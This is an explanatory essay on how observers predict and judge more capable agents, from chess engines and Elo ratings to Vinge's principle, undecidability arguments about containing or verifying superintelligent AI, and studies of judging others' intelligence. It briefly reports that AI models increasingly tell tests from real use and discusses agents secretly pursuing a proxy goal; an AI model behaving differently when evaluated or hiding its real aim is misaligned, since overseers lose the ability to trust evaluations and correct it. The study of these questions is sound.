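# How people predict and judge agents more capable than themselves

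## What counts as predicting or judging a more capable agent

A *more capable agent* is a person or system that reliably does better than the observer at a given task. A patient listening to a surgeon has to predict or judge such an agent, and so does a chess player facing a stronger opponent. Researchers in psychology, economics, computer science, and the study of games and fiction have examined what observers can predict about these agents, what they can check afterwards, and where their expectations come from.

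Suppose a club player with a rating of 1,600 plays Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. She knows before the first move that she will lose, but not how. Around move fifteen she expects the program to bring out a knight, but it pushes a pawn at the edge of the board. She cannot tell whether the move is deep or pointless. Twenty moves later her position has collapsed, and she still cannot tell whether the pawn move contributed.

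### Four tasks at one board

*Predicting the act* means saying in advance which particular move, answer or step the agent will choose. The club player got the pawn push wrong, but she will predict the engine's reply correctly when she captures a piece and it has only one sensible way to recapture. Success is therefore a matter of degree, and a raw count of correct guesses can overstate her skill because it includes moves that anyone would have found. According to Vinge's principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, she could not predict every one of the engine's moves without being as strong as it is.

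*Predicting the outcome* means saying what result the agent will bring about, without knowing the steps. She got this right, but her brother, who has never learned how a knight moves, could have made the same forecast from her opponent's name. The forecast is also very coarse. "I will lose" is a safe prediction, "I will lose before move forty" is less safe, and "I will lose because my king gets stuck in the centre" partly predicts the moves.

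In this game nobody had to *recognise that the other is more capable*, because the program's label already showed that it was. If she played an anonymous account online instead, she would have to judge from the results. She could learn little from one defeat, since a player only slightly better than her would often beat her. But she could learn a lot about her opponent's ability from twenty defeats in a row, even if she had not understood any of its moves.

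*Judging whether a given move or answer is good* happens after the agent has produced it. She could not judge the pawn push, but she can judge a checkmate, even one she did not foresee, by checking that every king move, block and capture fails. Checking a move is sometimes much easier than finding it. She could ask a master or a second engine about the pawn push, but then she would need a reason to trust that adviser, which is the recognition problem again.

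A person can usually have some of these abilities without the others. But if the club player could judge every possible move correctly, she could go through the legal moves one at a time and play the best of them, and given enough time she would be as strong as the engine. She therefore can't judge a more capable agent's moves perfectly, just as she can't predict them perfectly. She can hope to judge some moves, with some help, and to know which ones those are.

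### Putting a number on the outcome

Chess has something that most fields lack, which is a good numerical forecast of who will win. An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* set out the standard version, in which a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_other − R_self)/400))

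If two players are rated equally, the exponent is 0 and each has an expected score of 0.5. If a player is rated 400 points above her opponent, the exponent is −1 and her expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With an 800-point gap, the exponent is −2 and her expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The two players' expected scores add up to 1, so the weaker player's is about 0.09 with a 400-point gap and 0.01 with an 800-point gap.

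An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it is not the probability of winning. A player who scores 91 points in a hundred games may have won 91 and lost 9, or won 82 and drawn 18. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, found that equally rated players drew between 35 and 55 per cent of their games, with more draws at higher ratings.

The reliability of such forecasts depends on their *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If a well-calibrated person gives 90 per cent to each of a hundred claims, about ninety turn out true. Berg tested the Elo formula in much this way, using about 2.1 million games played after 1990 between people rated at least 2,000. He subtracted the predicted score from the actual score in every game. The player with the white pieces scored 0.04 of a point more than predicted on average,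 equivalent to some 35 rating points, an advantage from moving first that the formula ignores. Otherwise Berg found the formula largely accurate, with a smaller bias that matters when the rating gap is wide, because human underdogs do somewhat better than predicted. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that favourites scored 88.2 per cent in the 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, a little under the 91 per cent the formula predicts.

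The correction grows at the far end of the scale. Berg gives the example of a 2,400 player with White against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2,872. The formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 0.06, and Berg's fitted model adds 0.09, though he warns that this estimate may be less accurate for a player as strong as Carlsen. The bias is reversed when engines play each other. In nearly 100,000 such games, the favourites did better than the formula predicts.

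A player with a low expected score can still win. *FIDE World Senior Team Championships 2026* (ChessStats, 2026) records a player rated 1726 beating one rated 2201 in April 2026. The formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 0.06 across that gap, or roughly one point in sixteen games. It would have been reasonable to give this result a 6 per cent chance, but badly calibrated to call it impossible.

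But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A spectator who gives each of White's twenty legal first moves a 5 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of them will occur, but hasn't predicted which move White will play. A useful forecast must also favour some outcomes over others. The Elo formula meets both requirements when forecasting game results. It uses past results and no knowledge of chess, which is why the club player's brother could use it.

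Subtracting her rating from Stockfish's does not give a reliable estimate of her chances against it, because ratings compare players only within the pool of opponents in which they earned them. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the same version of Stockfish 4093 points on one list and 3829 on another. The two lists cover different variants of chess with shuffled starting positions, and the 264-point difference does not show which variant Stockfish plays better. Engines on such lists earn their points against other engines. For a gap of 2,000 points, the rating formula predicts that the weaker side will score one point in a hundred thousand games. Stockfish is certainly the stronger player, but the exact figure means very little when a human plays an engine.

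The rating arithmetic also limits how well a player can judge stronger opponents from her own results. An opponent rated 800 points above her scores 99 out of 100 against her, and one rated 2,000 points above her scores practically 100, so she can hardly tell the two apart. She can tell from her results that an opponent is stronger but have almost no idea by how much. To find that out, someone would have to match her opponents against each other.

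### Capability belongs to a domain

"More capable" always means more capable at something, and an agent can be far ahead of an observer in one domain and well behind in another. A chess rating measures only skill at chess, and Stockfish, a chess engine, cannot draft a letter. Similarly, a surgeon may know far less about tax than the patient does. The domain is at least obvious when a system is built for a single task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with input from over 100 experts, uses the term *narrow AI* for systems built for one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess.

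It is much less obvious with a *large language model* (LLM), an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text. It answers questions, writes prose or code and, when given tools, carries out tasks. The model is a network of connections with adjustable strengths, or *weights*. During training, an algorithm changes the weights whenever the output differs from the target, over billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine the model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Because a model's abilities come from training and not from rules written by hand, its developers have to test it to find out what it can do, much as everyone else does.

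Bengio and colleagues call the capabilities of AI systems "jagged". On evidence from 2025, leading models solved graduate-level problems in mathematics and science but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Bengio and colleagues also cite a test in which models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. Particular weaknesses come and go as developers release new models, but the difficulty of inferring one ability from another is more lasting. We can safely assume that a person who proves a hard theorem can count, but we need separate evidence that a model can.

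An *AI agent* is a model together with software that lets it act towards a goal set by a user, for instance by searching the web, running programs or changing files. Definitions vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) uses four criteria rather than choosing one. The system must operate with little human oversight. It must be able to break a high-level objective into smaller goals, which in practice means using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It must change something in its environment, not only converse. It must also handle new and loosely worded tasks. A chess engine fails this last criterion however well it plays, so it is not an AI agent. "Agent" on its own is broader and also covers people and chess engines.

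The four tasks look rather different here than in chess. Predicting the act may mean predicting a chain of hundreds of steps, most of them routine. The outcome is the state in which the system leaves someone's files or accounts, rather than a win or a loss, and the user may never have said exactly which states would count as success.

### Where there is no rating list

The same problem arises wherever people depend on someone who knows more. A patient cannot predict a doctor's diagnosis and can seldom judge it. He can see whether he gets better, but many patients recover despite bad treatment and some die despite good treatment. An employer hiring a specialist whose skill nobody in the firm has must rely on the interview, the references and the degree. Voters choose between candidates on issues that they, and sometimes the candidates, don't understand, and the results arrive years later,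 when they are hard to separate from the effects of other events. Chess players, by contrast, get a clear result within hours and can play again the next day. Without such results, even predicting the outcome, which is easy in chess, becomes hard. People then fall back on signs of competence, such as a title or a confident manner, and how reliable those signs are is an empirical question.

Developers of AI systems are now in a similar position with their own products, at least for some tasks. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, under competition-like conditions. Bengio and colleagues report this as a gold-medal performance. They also describe systems that diagnosed more accurately than physicians in some simulated settings but were not reliable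 enough for real clinics. Fattahi (2026), in a commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* published under the same title, describes AI agents that placed in the top 5 per cent in cybersecurity competitions.

In each of these examples, people know the systems did well because someone could check the work. Mathematicians can check a proof they did not find, simulated patients come with a reference diagnosis, and competitions are scored. Judging an answer is harder when nobody knows the correct one, and Bengio and colleagues warn that users then tend to trust wrong answers because they are worded fluently and confidently. Good test results also may not carry over to real use. Systems often do worse in practice than in controlled evaluations, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. A chess engine's record does not have this problem, because the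 engine plays the same way whether or not anyone is keeping score.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how people predict and judge more capable agents. Theoretical arguments can establish what follows if an agent is more capable, but not whether a particular agent is. Experiments on judging other people can compare opinions with measured skill. The record of chess and Go programs includes what experts expected before the results were known. In experiments with AI systems, researchers can know the right answer and vary what the judge sees. Incident reports document surprises outside the laboratory, but they can't be used to estimate how often surprises occur, because people rarely file a report when an agent behaves as expected. Studies of fiction and its audiences can trace where an expectation came from, but not whether it is true.

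## The argument that the moves are unpredictable but the result is not

The club player foresaw her loss to Stockfish but not the pawn push. The novelist Vernor Vinge met the same difficulty when he tried to write about characters cleverer than himself. In essays from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, developed it into a general argument about prediction. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, according to Arbital's *Deep Blue*. Arbital is an online reference work with many articles on *AI alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend.

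### Vinge's principle, premise by premise

The argument has two premises.

1. Whoever could predict every move of a better player could play those moves.
2. Whoever could play those moves would be as good as that player.

A weaker player cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves, because then she could play them herself and would not be weaker. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this claim to domains too complicated for perfect play and to predictions made without the help of a machine.

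The argument needs a complicated game. In tic-tac-toe, an adult who knows the basic strategy never loses, so no opponent can be more capable than she is. She still can't always predict a perfect opponent's first move, because a corner, the centre and an edge all lead to a draw. Being able to predict every move would make her as skilled as her opponent, but two masters of the same strength still regularly surprise each other.

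Forced moves are also consistent with the argument, because its conclusion is only that she cannot predict *every* move. She could still predict most of them. Suppose she predicts each of the engine's forty moves with probability 0.95, independently of the others. She will miss two moves in an average game and predict every move in about one game in eight (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13). If she played the moves she predicted, those two misses could lose her the game if they were blunders, or make no difference if they were about as good as the engine's moves. She can therefore predict most of the engine's moves and still be a much weaker player.

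Anyone who can predict a chess move can also play it, but a tennis spectator might foresee every serve and be unable to hit one. Similarly, a patient who has read the surgeon's plan for an operation might be unable to perform it. Vinge's principle is therefore about skill in choosing what to do. It applies quite well to a large language model, since anyone who could predict its answer word for word could write it down.

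A club player with a copy of Stockfish could learn the program's moves in advance by running her copy with the same settings and the same amount of calculation. But she could also play those moves, as people who cheat with an engine do, so she and her copy together are as strong as Stockfish. The principle still holds for the pair, and the player is no better at predicting the moves on her own.

Extra time has the same effect. A reader commenting on the Arbital article asks whether we could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. In principle we could. Suppose a program examines a million positions before it moves, and a person needs one minute for each. Working without sleep, she would need almost two years to find one move. Given that much time, she would also play as well as the program, so this is not a counterexample. But it shows that "better" always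 means better within some time limit. The same reader suspects that Deep Blue is faster than we are but not more intelligent. That may be true, but it makes little difference to prediction, because we have to make a forecast before the program moves.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Deep Blue's programmers could no longer predict its moves once they had made it better at chess than they were. They still knew that it would try to win, and the better they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. *Vingean uncertainty* is this combination of less confidence about an agent's particular acts and more confidence about their outcome as the agent becomes more capable.

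Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a thought experiment in which the club player writes down a probability for every legal move before each of Deep Blue's moves. An imaginary program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. Her forecast at every turn is therefore the same for both programs, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

A simplified game shows how this is possible. Suppose the game depends on three positions. Each has two plausible moves, one sound and one losing, and she can't tell which is which, so she gives each a probability of 50 per cent. Deep Blue plays the sound move every time. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin, so it gets through all three positions with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. Her forecasts of the single moves are equally well calibrated for both programs, but they leave out the fact that only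 Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is sound.

The rules of chess determine which of the two moves is sound. Someone with *logical omniscience*, the philosophers' term for the ability to follow rules to all their consequences, would give Deep Blue's choice a probability of 100 per cent. A RandomBlue that drew from that person's forecast would play exactly like Deep Blue, and the puzzle would disappear. Nobody is logically omniscient, which is why a person's beliefs about the result can contain information that her beliefs about each move lack.

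Information theory puts numbers on the difference. It measures the uncertainty of a forecast in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, by adding up −p × log₂ p over all the possibilities. The move and the result come out as follows:

20 equally likely moves: log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits

a result expected with probability 0.99: −0.99 × log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits

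(The 0.99 here is the probability that Deep Blue wins, not an Elo expected score.) These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because uncertainty about a question with two possible answers can't exceed one bit. A fairer comparison is with each figure's own maximum: the player has all the uncertainty she could have about the move, and 8 per cent of the uncertainty she could have about the result. She also usually knows more about the move than this. If she gives 90 per cent to an obvious recapture and divides the rest equally among nineteen other moves, her uncertainty falls to about 0.9 bits.

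The strongest agents are not always the hardest to predict. A beginner who picks at random from twenty legal moves produces 4.3 bits of uncertainty, the most that any player, including a grandmaster or an engine, can produce. A grandmaster may well be easier to predict than the beginner, because he avoids senseless moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* likewise allows for programs that are less competent than people but still unpredictable, because they search among options that people have trouble handling. Unpredictable moves are a sign of capability only if they tend to turn out well for the agent that makes them.

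### Why an unexpected move is probably a good one

Suppose Deep Blue plays a move that the club player gave only a 5 per cent chance. She should now expect the rest of the game to go worse for her than she had thought. If RandomBlue plays the same move in the same position, she should expect to win sooner.

This is because Deep Blue plays whichever move it rates highest, so she learns from its choice that it rated that move above all the others, including the one she expected. Suppose she thought a knight move would give it a 55 to 65 per cent chance of winning and a pawn push anything from 40 to 70 per cent. If it pushes the pawn and she trusts its ratings, the pawn push must give it at least a 55 per cent chance. The knight move may also be worse than she thought. But the pawn push had to beat every alternative, and a move she considered so unlikely could hardly do that unless it was much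 better than she had estimated. She learns nothing like this from RandomBlue's choice, so she can go on thinking that the move is poor.

This reasoning only works if she already knows that her opponent is strong. Suppose an anonymous opponent is equally likely to be an engine or a beginner, and plays an odd move that engines choose 2 per cent of the time in such positions and beginners 10 per cent. The probability that she is facing an engine falls from 50 per cent to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 17 per cent, so the move should reassure her, even though the same move from Deep Blue should worry her.

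Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent *instrumentally efficient*, relative to an observer and within a domain, if its strategy always serves the agent's own preferences at least as well as any strategy the observer can think of. An agent is *epistemically efficient* relative to an observer if the observer can't predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. The model for this is the short-term price of a heavily traded share. The price may well be wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably tell whether it is too high or too low.

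The club player should treat a modern chess engine as efficient relative to her, because it won't make a mistake that she can recognise. A grandmaster with hours to think should not, since some engine moves that look like errors to him may be errors. According to Arbital, no agent is known to be instrumentally efficient relative to all of humanity outside very limited domains. One commenter considered Google Maps as a candidate, but estimated that when its directions look stupid, there is about a 40 per cent chance that they are. Another commenter objects that few arguments about advanced AI need such a strong property, because people usually have in mind systems that are smarter than humans in only some ways. This is a serious limitation, because current language models have uneven abilities, and an observer who assumed that every odd answer was brilliant would often be wrong.

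Where efficiency does hold, we can use it to rule out some acts, but not to predict which act the agent will choose. Suppose someone claims that a very capable program devoted to making paperclips would follow plan X, and we can think of a plan Y that would make more paperclips. Then the program will not follow X, unless Y has a flaw that we missed or X is better than it looks.

### What the forecast of the result depends on

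The club player's brother predicted her defeat because he knew that Stockfish was trying to win and that it was good at chess. His forecast would have been worthless if he had known only one of these things. In one variant of chess, the aim is to lose all one's pieces, and an engine built for it would be easy to beat at ordinary chess. A father who is letting his daughter win will lose to her however good he is at the game. An Elo rating reflects both skill and the aim of winning, because it sums up games in which the player was nearly always trying to win.

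The programmers of a chess engine write its goal into the software. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that nobody can take an AI system's goal for granted if the system has learned from data. They consider several accounts of such a goal. It might be a summary of what the system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits desire carrots because they tend to eat them. But then we need to know how the system will behave before we can know its goal. Or the system might acquire the goal in training, in which case its developers may be mistaken about what the goal is. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze may have come to favour the colour red, and may start painting the floor once it has paint. Building the goal in by hand would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no reason to expect that developers will build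 advanced systems this way soon.

Their charge of circularity seems too strong. Someone who has watched a rabbit eat a hundred carrots can predict without circularity that it will eat the next one. Similarly, Arbital suggests that if a short description fits the results of everything an agent has done so far, an observer may guess that this result is the agent's goal and expect more of the same. Such predictions become difficult in new situations, such as when the rabbit meets a vegetable it has never seen.

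Some forecasts don't require knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. Anyone who found it could work out that the cables carried electrical power efficiently, and that its builders were highly intelligent, without knowing what the power was for. Nearly every goal requires resources such as energy, so we can expect agents with different goals to take some of the same steps, which writers on AI call *instrumental convergence*. Such forecasts are very coarse, however, and we still wouldn't know whether we would like what the machine is for.

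### How far past behaviour fixes behaviour in new settings

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer about an agent when it enters a setting where she has never seen it. In their analysis, the agent has a *world model*, a set of assumptions about what causes what, and always makes the decision that is best according to that model. The observer can't inspect the model and sees only the agent's decisions in a familiar setting and their consequences. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the familiar setting.

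The setting then changes. The agent is *weakly predictable* in the new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision beats it under every world model that fits what she has seen. It is *strongly predictable* if she can rule out every decision but one.

The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar population, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Among these patients, B always works and A works half the time. Among the rest, each treatment works for one patient in three. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Which treatment will the system choose for them?

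B looks like the obvious answer, but it doesn't follow from the data. The observer has seen how people respond when their blood pressure is good without the drug. The other 60 per cent may differ from them in some hidden way, such as fitness, and nobody has seen how they respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Perhaps all of them would recover, or perhaps none. This leaves a wide range for each treatment's success rate:

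treatment A: from 0.2 to 0.8

treatment B: from 0.4 to 1.0

The observer could rule out A only if the worst case for B were better than the best case for A, but B's worst case is 0.4 and A's best is 0.8. She can't rule out B either, because A's worst case is 0.2 and B's best is 1.0. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the data equally well. In one, B succeeds more often, by 0.8 to 0.2, and in the other A does, by 0.8 to 0.4. The system may be acting on either model, so it is not even weakly predictable.

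The result would be different if good blood pressure had been more common among the familiar patients. Suppose 90 per cent of them had it, and the treatments worked as well for them as before. The worst case for B would then be 0.90 and the best case for A 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, so the observer could rule out A and, with only two treatments available, would know that the system would choose B. In general, the more often the agent has already met the new conditions, the more an observer can learn from its past behaviour.

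If the observer knows only that certain features of the setting have changed, and not how, she can't rule out any decision, however long she has watched the agent. Seeing it in several settings narrows the possibilities, but they widen if its beliefs are only approximately correct or if its real goal differs from the one the observer has been measuring. Bellot and colleagues express this as limits on the agent's preference for one treatment over the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the original example, its preference for B over A is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. If the agent secretly aims at a measure of its own, which agrees with the official measure at least 90 per cent of the time when the official one indicates health, the lower limit drops to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the limit is −1, and she has learned nothing about what the agent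 will choose.

These limits are worst cases, calculated over every world model that fits the data, including some very contrived ones. An observer who knows something about the causes at work can do better, and Bellot and colleagues show that even fairly mild assumptions about those causes help. The limits also don't depend on the agent's superior ability. A mediocre doctor who had learned from the same patients would be just as hard to predict, because the missing facts are about the patients.

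### Options that nobody has listed

In chess, the observer can at least list the options. The pawn push surprised the club player, but it was a legal move, so she could have given it a probability. She could not do this for a rival company's next product or for the way an AI agent will carry out a loosely worded task. *Cognitive uncontainability* means that an observer can't imagine or search through all of an agent's options in a domain.

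Its strong form occurs when the agent relies on facts the observer doesn't know, so she would not recognise its plan as good even if she saw it in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because he doesn't know the physics that makes it work. Checking a plan is often easier than producing one, but he couldn't check this one until someone built the machine and switched it on.

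This is more likely to happen in some domains than in others. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem *rich* if additional computing power keeps producing better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, and neither is guessing the combination of a perfectly made lock, where a genius has no better chance than anyone else. Most practical problems are much richer than these, and even a domain that is not rich can become so if the agent can act outside it. For example, a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe can only draw against a competent human, but it might win if it could pay someone to distract her.

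The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposing view that human understanding has no such ceiling. One argument for this comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing observed that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, working under strict discipline, can carry out any program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, adds the thesis, which he links to Deutsch's 1985 work, that a *Turing machine*, an idealised simple computer, can compute anything that any physical system can. If both claims are correct, a person with enough paper and time could work out anything that a machine could. The remaining differences would be in speed and memory.

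The argument is a good one, but carrying out a calculation is not the same as understanding it. Someone who worked through Deep Blue's program by hand would get the right move but might have no idea why it was right. The argument therefore also needs the assumption that people can learn any explanation if they have enough time and help. The air conditioner is some evidence for this, since a patient teacher could presumably have explained it to the man in the eleventh century. But this does not contradict Vinge's principle, which is about what an observer can predict before the agent acts. Even if we can eventually understand everything a more capable agent does, we may not understand it in time to predict it.

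### Stronger claims of unpredictability

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a *superintelligence*, an AI system smarter than any person. The proof applies Vinge's principle to a different agent and has the same limits, since it rules out only predicting every decision, unaided and in time.

Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He allows that forecasts can be better than random, and that we may be able to predict overall outcomes without knowing the steps. He also quotes people who thought Vinge had exaggerated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the values of the people who create a superintelligence could tell us a good deal about the world it would shape. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics exclude many outcomes for any agent.

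Yampolskiy's proof does not establish his conclusion that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. The club player can't predict Stockfish's next move, but she knows it will be legal because the software accepts only legal moves. People can be safe from an agent they can't predict if they can limit what it does. It may be extremely hard to limit a system that is smarter than they are and acts in the real world, but that needs a separate argument.

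Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint whose journal version appeared in 2021, base their argument on the *halting problem*. This is the problem of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that no general procedure can solve it. Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether a procedure could determine, for any program and input, whether running it will harm people. They then describe a program that does two things in order:

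1. It runs some other program T on an input I.
2. If T stops, it harms people.

This program causes harm if T stops on input I, and otherwise it never gets to the second step. We could therefore use a perfect harm-checker to determine whether T stops, for any T and I. Since no procedure can do that, there is no perfect harm-checker.

The proof is valid, but it has very little to do with intelligence, because the program in it has two steps and isn't clever. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that similar questions are undecidable for tiny machines. One with only five working states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops, and no general method can tell which small machines will write the most symbols before stopping. If the result shows that superintelligence is unpredictable, it shows the same about very simple software. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point with a pocket calculator.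 No procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves like a calculator, but engineers can still build reliable calculators because they only have to verify their own program.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that verification methods work only for very restricted programs, while a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. This is a reasonable worry about how hard verification would be, but the proof doesn't settle it, because an agent that can run any program need not let the result affect how it treats people.

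They also use *Rice's theorem* to claim that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent. The theorem states that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox objects that it applies only to properties that depend solely on a program's outputs for each input. He conjectures that intelligence also depends on speed, since we would think less of a chatbot that took a year to answer each question. If so, two programs could give identical answers even though only one was intelligent, and the theorem would not apply. Fox does not claim that a test for intelligence exists, and he proves that some properties the theorem doesn't cover are also undecidable.

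Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They conclude that developers should build guarantees into the design, including a guarantee that the system stops after a finite number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that this approach helps only with one fixed system at a time, and that checking even one may take impractically long. If a system can rewrite itself, no general procedure can determine whether it will still be safe after the next change. He infers that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

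That inference seems too strong, because a question that no procedure can answer in every case may still be easy to answer in a particular case. For example, a program could rewrite itself every day so that it prints the next whole number. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but it would still be easy to prove that it will only ever print whole numbers. This program is nothing like the general intelligence that Gumbau Mezquita has in mind, but it shows that change alone does not prevent a proof.

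Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want an argument that applies to particular intelligent systems, so they start from deliberation. They claim that no intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a simple method existed for predicting whether a system's decisions will be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply it to itself and know the result of its deliberation in advance. They conclude that no such method can exist. They admit that they have no proof of their claim about deliberation and rely on its intuitive plausibility.

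Unpredictability is plausible for exact decisions and much less so for broad ones. A woman who hasn't yet decided what to cook for her family can be as sure that she won't decide to poison them as she is of anything else. She may not be absolutely certain, but nobody is absolutely certain that a pocket calculator will give the right answer either, and people are right to rely on it.

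## How well people judge the intelligence and skill of other people

The club player knew from Stockfish's name that it was stronger, but we have no rating for a new colleague or a doctor. To decide whether they are more capable than we are, we have to go by how they talk, or by work we may only half understand. Psychologists test how accurate such judgments are by comparing them with the test scores of the people being judged.

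### Intelligence in a one-minute video

*Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes a study of who judges intelligence well, by Christoph Heine, Johannes Zimmermann, Daniel Leising and Michael Dufner. The researchers showed 198 judges fifty one-minute videos of people who had already taken three intelligence tests. In the videos, these people read a weather report aloud, talked about something they had recently enjoyed, explained the word "symmetry" or acted in a short role play. After each video, the judges rated the person's intelligence on a five-point scale. The judges also took the same three tests.

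Some judges consistently did better than others. People who were more intelligent, better at perceiving emotions or more satisfied with their lives tended to be more accurate. The good judges relied on how clearly targets pronounced their words, what they said and the vocabulary they used. Heine and colleagues had also expected women and people high in empathy, openness or social curiosity to judge better, but none of these characteristics made a difference.

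It makes sense to rely on speech, and people believe they rely on something similar. In *An investigation of self-rated cues believed to influence the judgment of intelligence*, 467 British participants rated 29 possible cues and put a person's knowledge first, ahead of looks and adornments. But speech reveals some differences better than others. A listener can hear when a speaker is struggling to find words, but she can't tell whether he has correctly used a term she doesn't know.

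Seventy-two per cent of the judges were university students, many of them studying psychology, so they may have known what to look for. The judges also saw only one minute of video, which is not much like working with someone for a year. This second worry is perhaps less serious, since Driebe, Sidari and colleagues conclude in *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive* that people can also detect intelligence in live interactions.

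A bigger difficulty in judging more capable agents is that a judge can be accurate across a whole group and still be unable to tell the people at the top apart. Suppose a judge rates fifty people on a five-point scale, and ten of them belong at each point. She places the lowest three groups correctly but gives everyone above them a 3 as well, because they all sound equally clever to her. A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers go together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Her ratings have a high correlation with the truth, 0.88, although she can't distinguish an average person from the cleverest one in the group.

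### Grading other people's tests

The *double burden* is the claim that people who lack a skill also lack the means to recognise it, in themselves and in others. In *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Dunning (2011) argues that the gaps in knowledge that lead people to a wrong answer also keep them from noticing that it is wrong or that someone else has chosen a better one. Someone who thinks "between you and I" is correct will write it and will also mark down a classmate who writes "between you and me". The claim is much less plausible for skills that people can judge by the result, since a spectator who can't serve at tennis can still recognise an ace.

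Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested the claim on grammar. They gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a test of twenty sentences, and the students decided whether the underlined part of each was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. Four to six weeks later, all 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back. Each estimated how many answers were right in each of five tests completed by other students. They knew that the five tests covered the range of scores in the class.

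The strong students graded more accurately than the weak ones. Kruger and Dunning calculated the correlation between each grader's five estimates and the five true scores, which averaged 0.66 for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones. The strong students' errors over the five tests added up to an average of 9.2 points, or about two per test, compared with 17.4 points, or about three and a half per test, for the weak students.

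The graders then looked at their own tests again and re-estimated how they ranked among their peers. Before grading, the weak students had placed themselves at the 61st percentile, when they were actually at the 10th. After reading five tests, most of them probably better than their own, they raised their estimate to the 65th, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The strong students raised theirs from the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to their actual position at the 89th. Kruger and Dunning argue that the strong students had overrated their classmates because they found the questions manageable and assumed everyone else did too, until they saw the others' answers.

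The groups are harder to compare because they graded different people relative to their own ability. The average student in the class got 13.3 answers right, the weak graders 9.2 and the strong graders 16.4, so the weak students mostly graded people better than themselves and the strong students mostly graded people worse than themselves. The weak students may be poor graders of everyone, or everyone may be poor at grading people better than themselves, which the strong students had to do less often. The video study has the same ambiguity, because a more intelligent judge will find fewer people above her among any fifty targets. Under either explanation, someone judging a more capable agent is likely to judge it badly, but only under the first would she also misjudge people less capable than herself.

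There is much less evidence about judging other people than about judging oneself. Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008) cite six works for the claim that poor performers have trouble telling their own right answers from their wrong ones, and two for the same claim about other people's answers. One of the two is the grammar study, and the other is *It Takes One To Know One* (Carney and Harrigan, 2003), a study of sensitivity to other people's feelings and situations.

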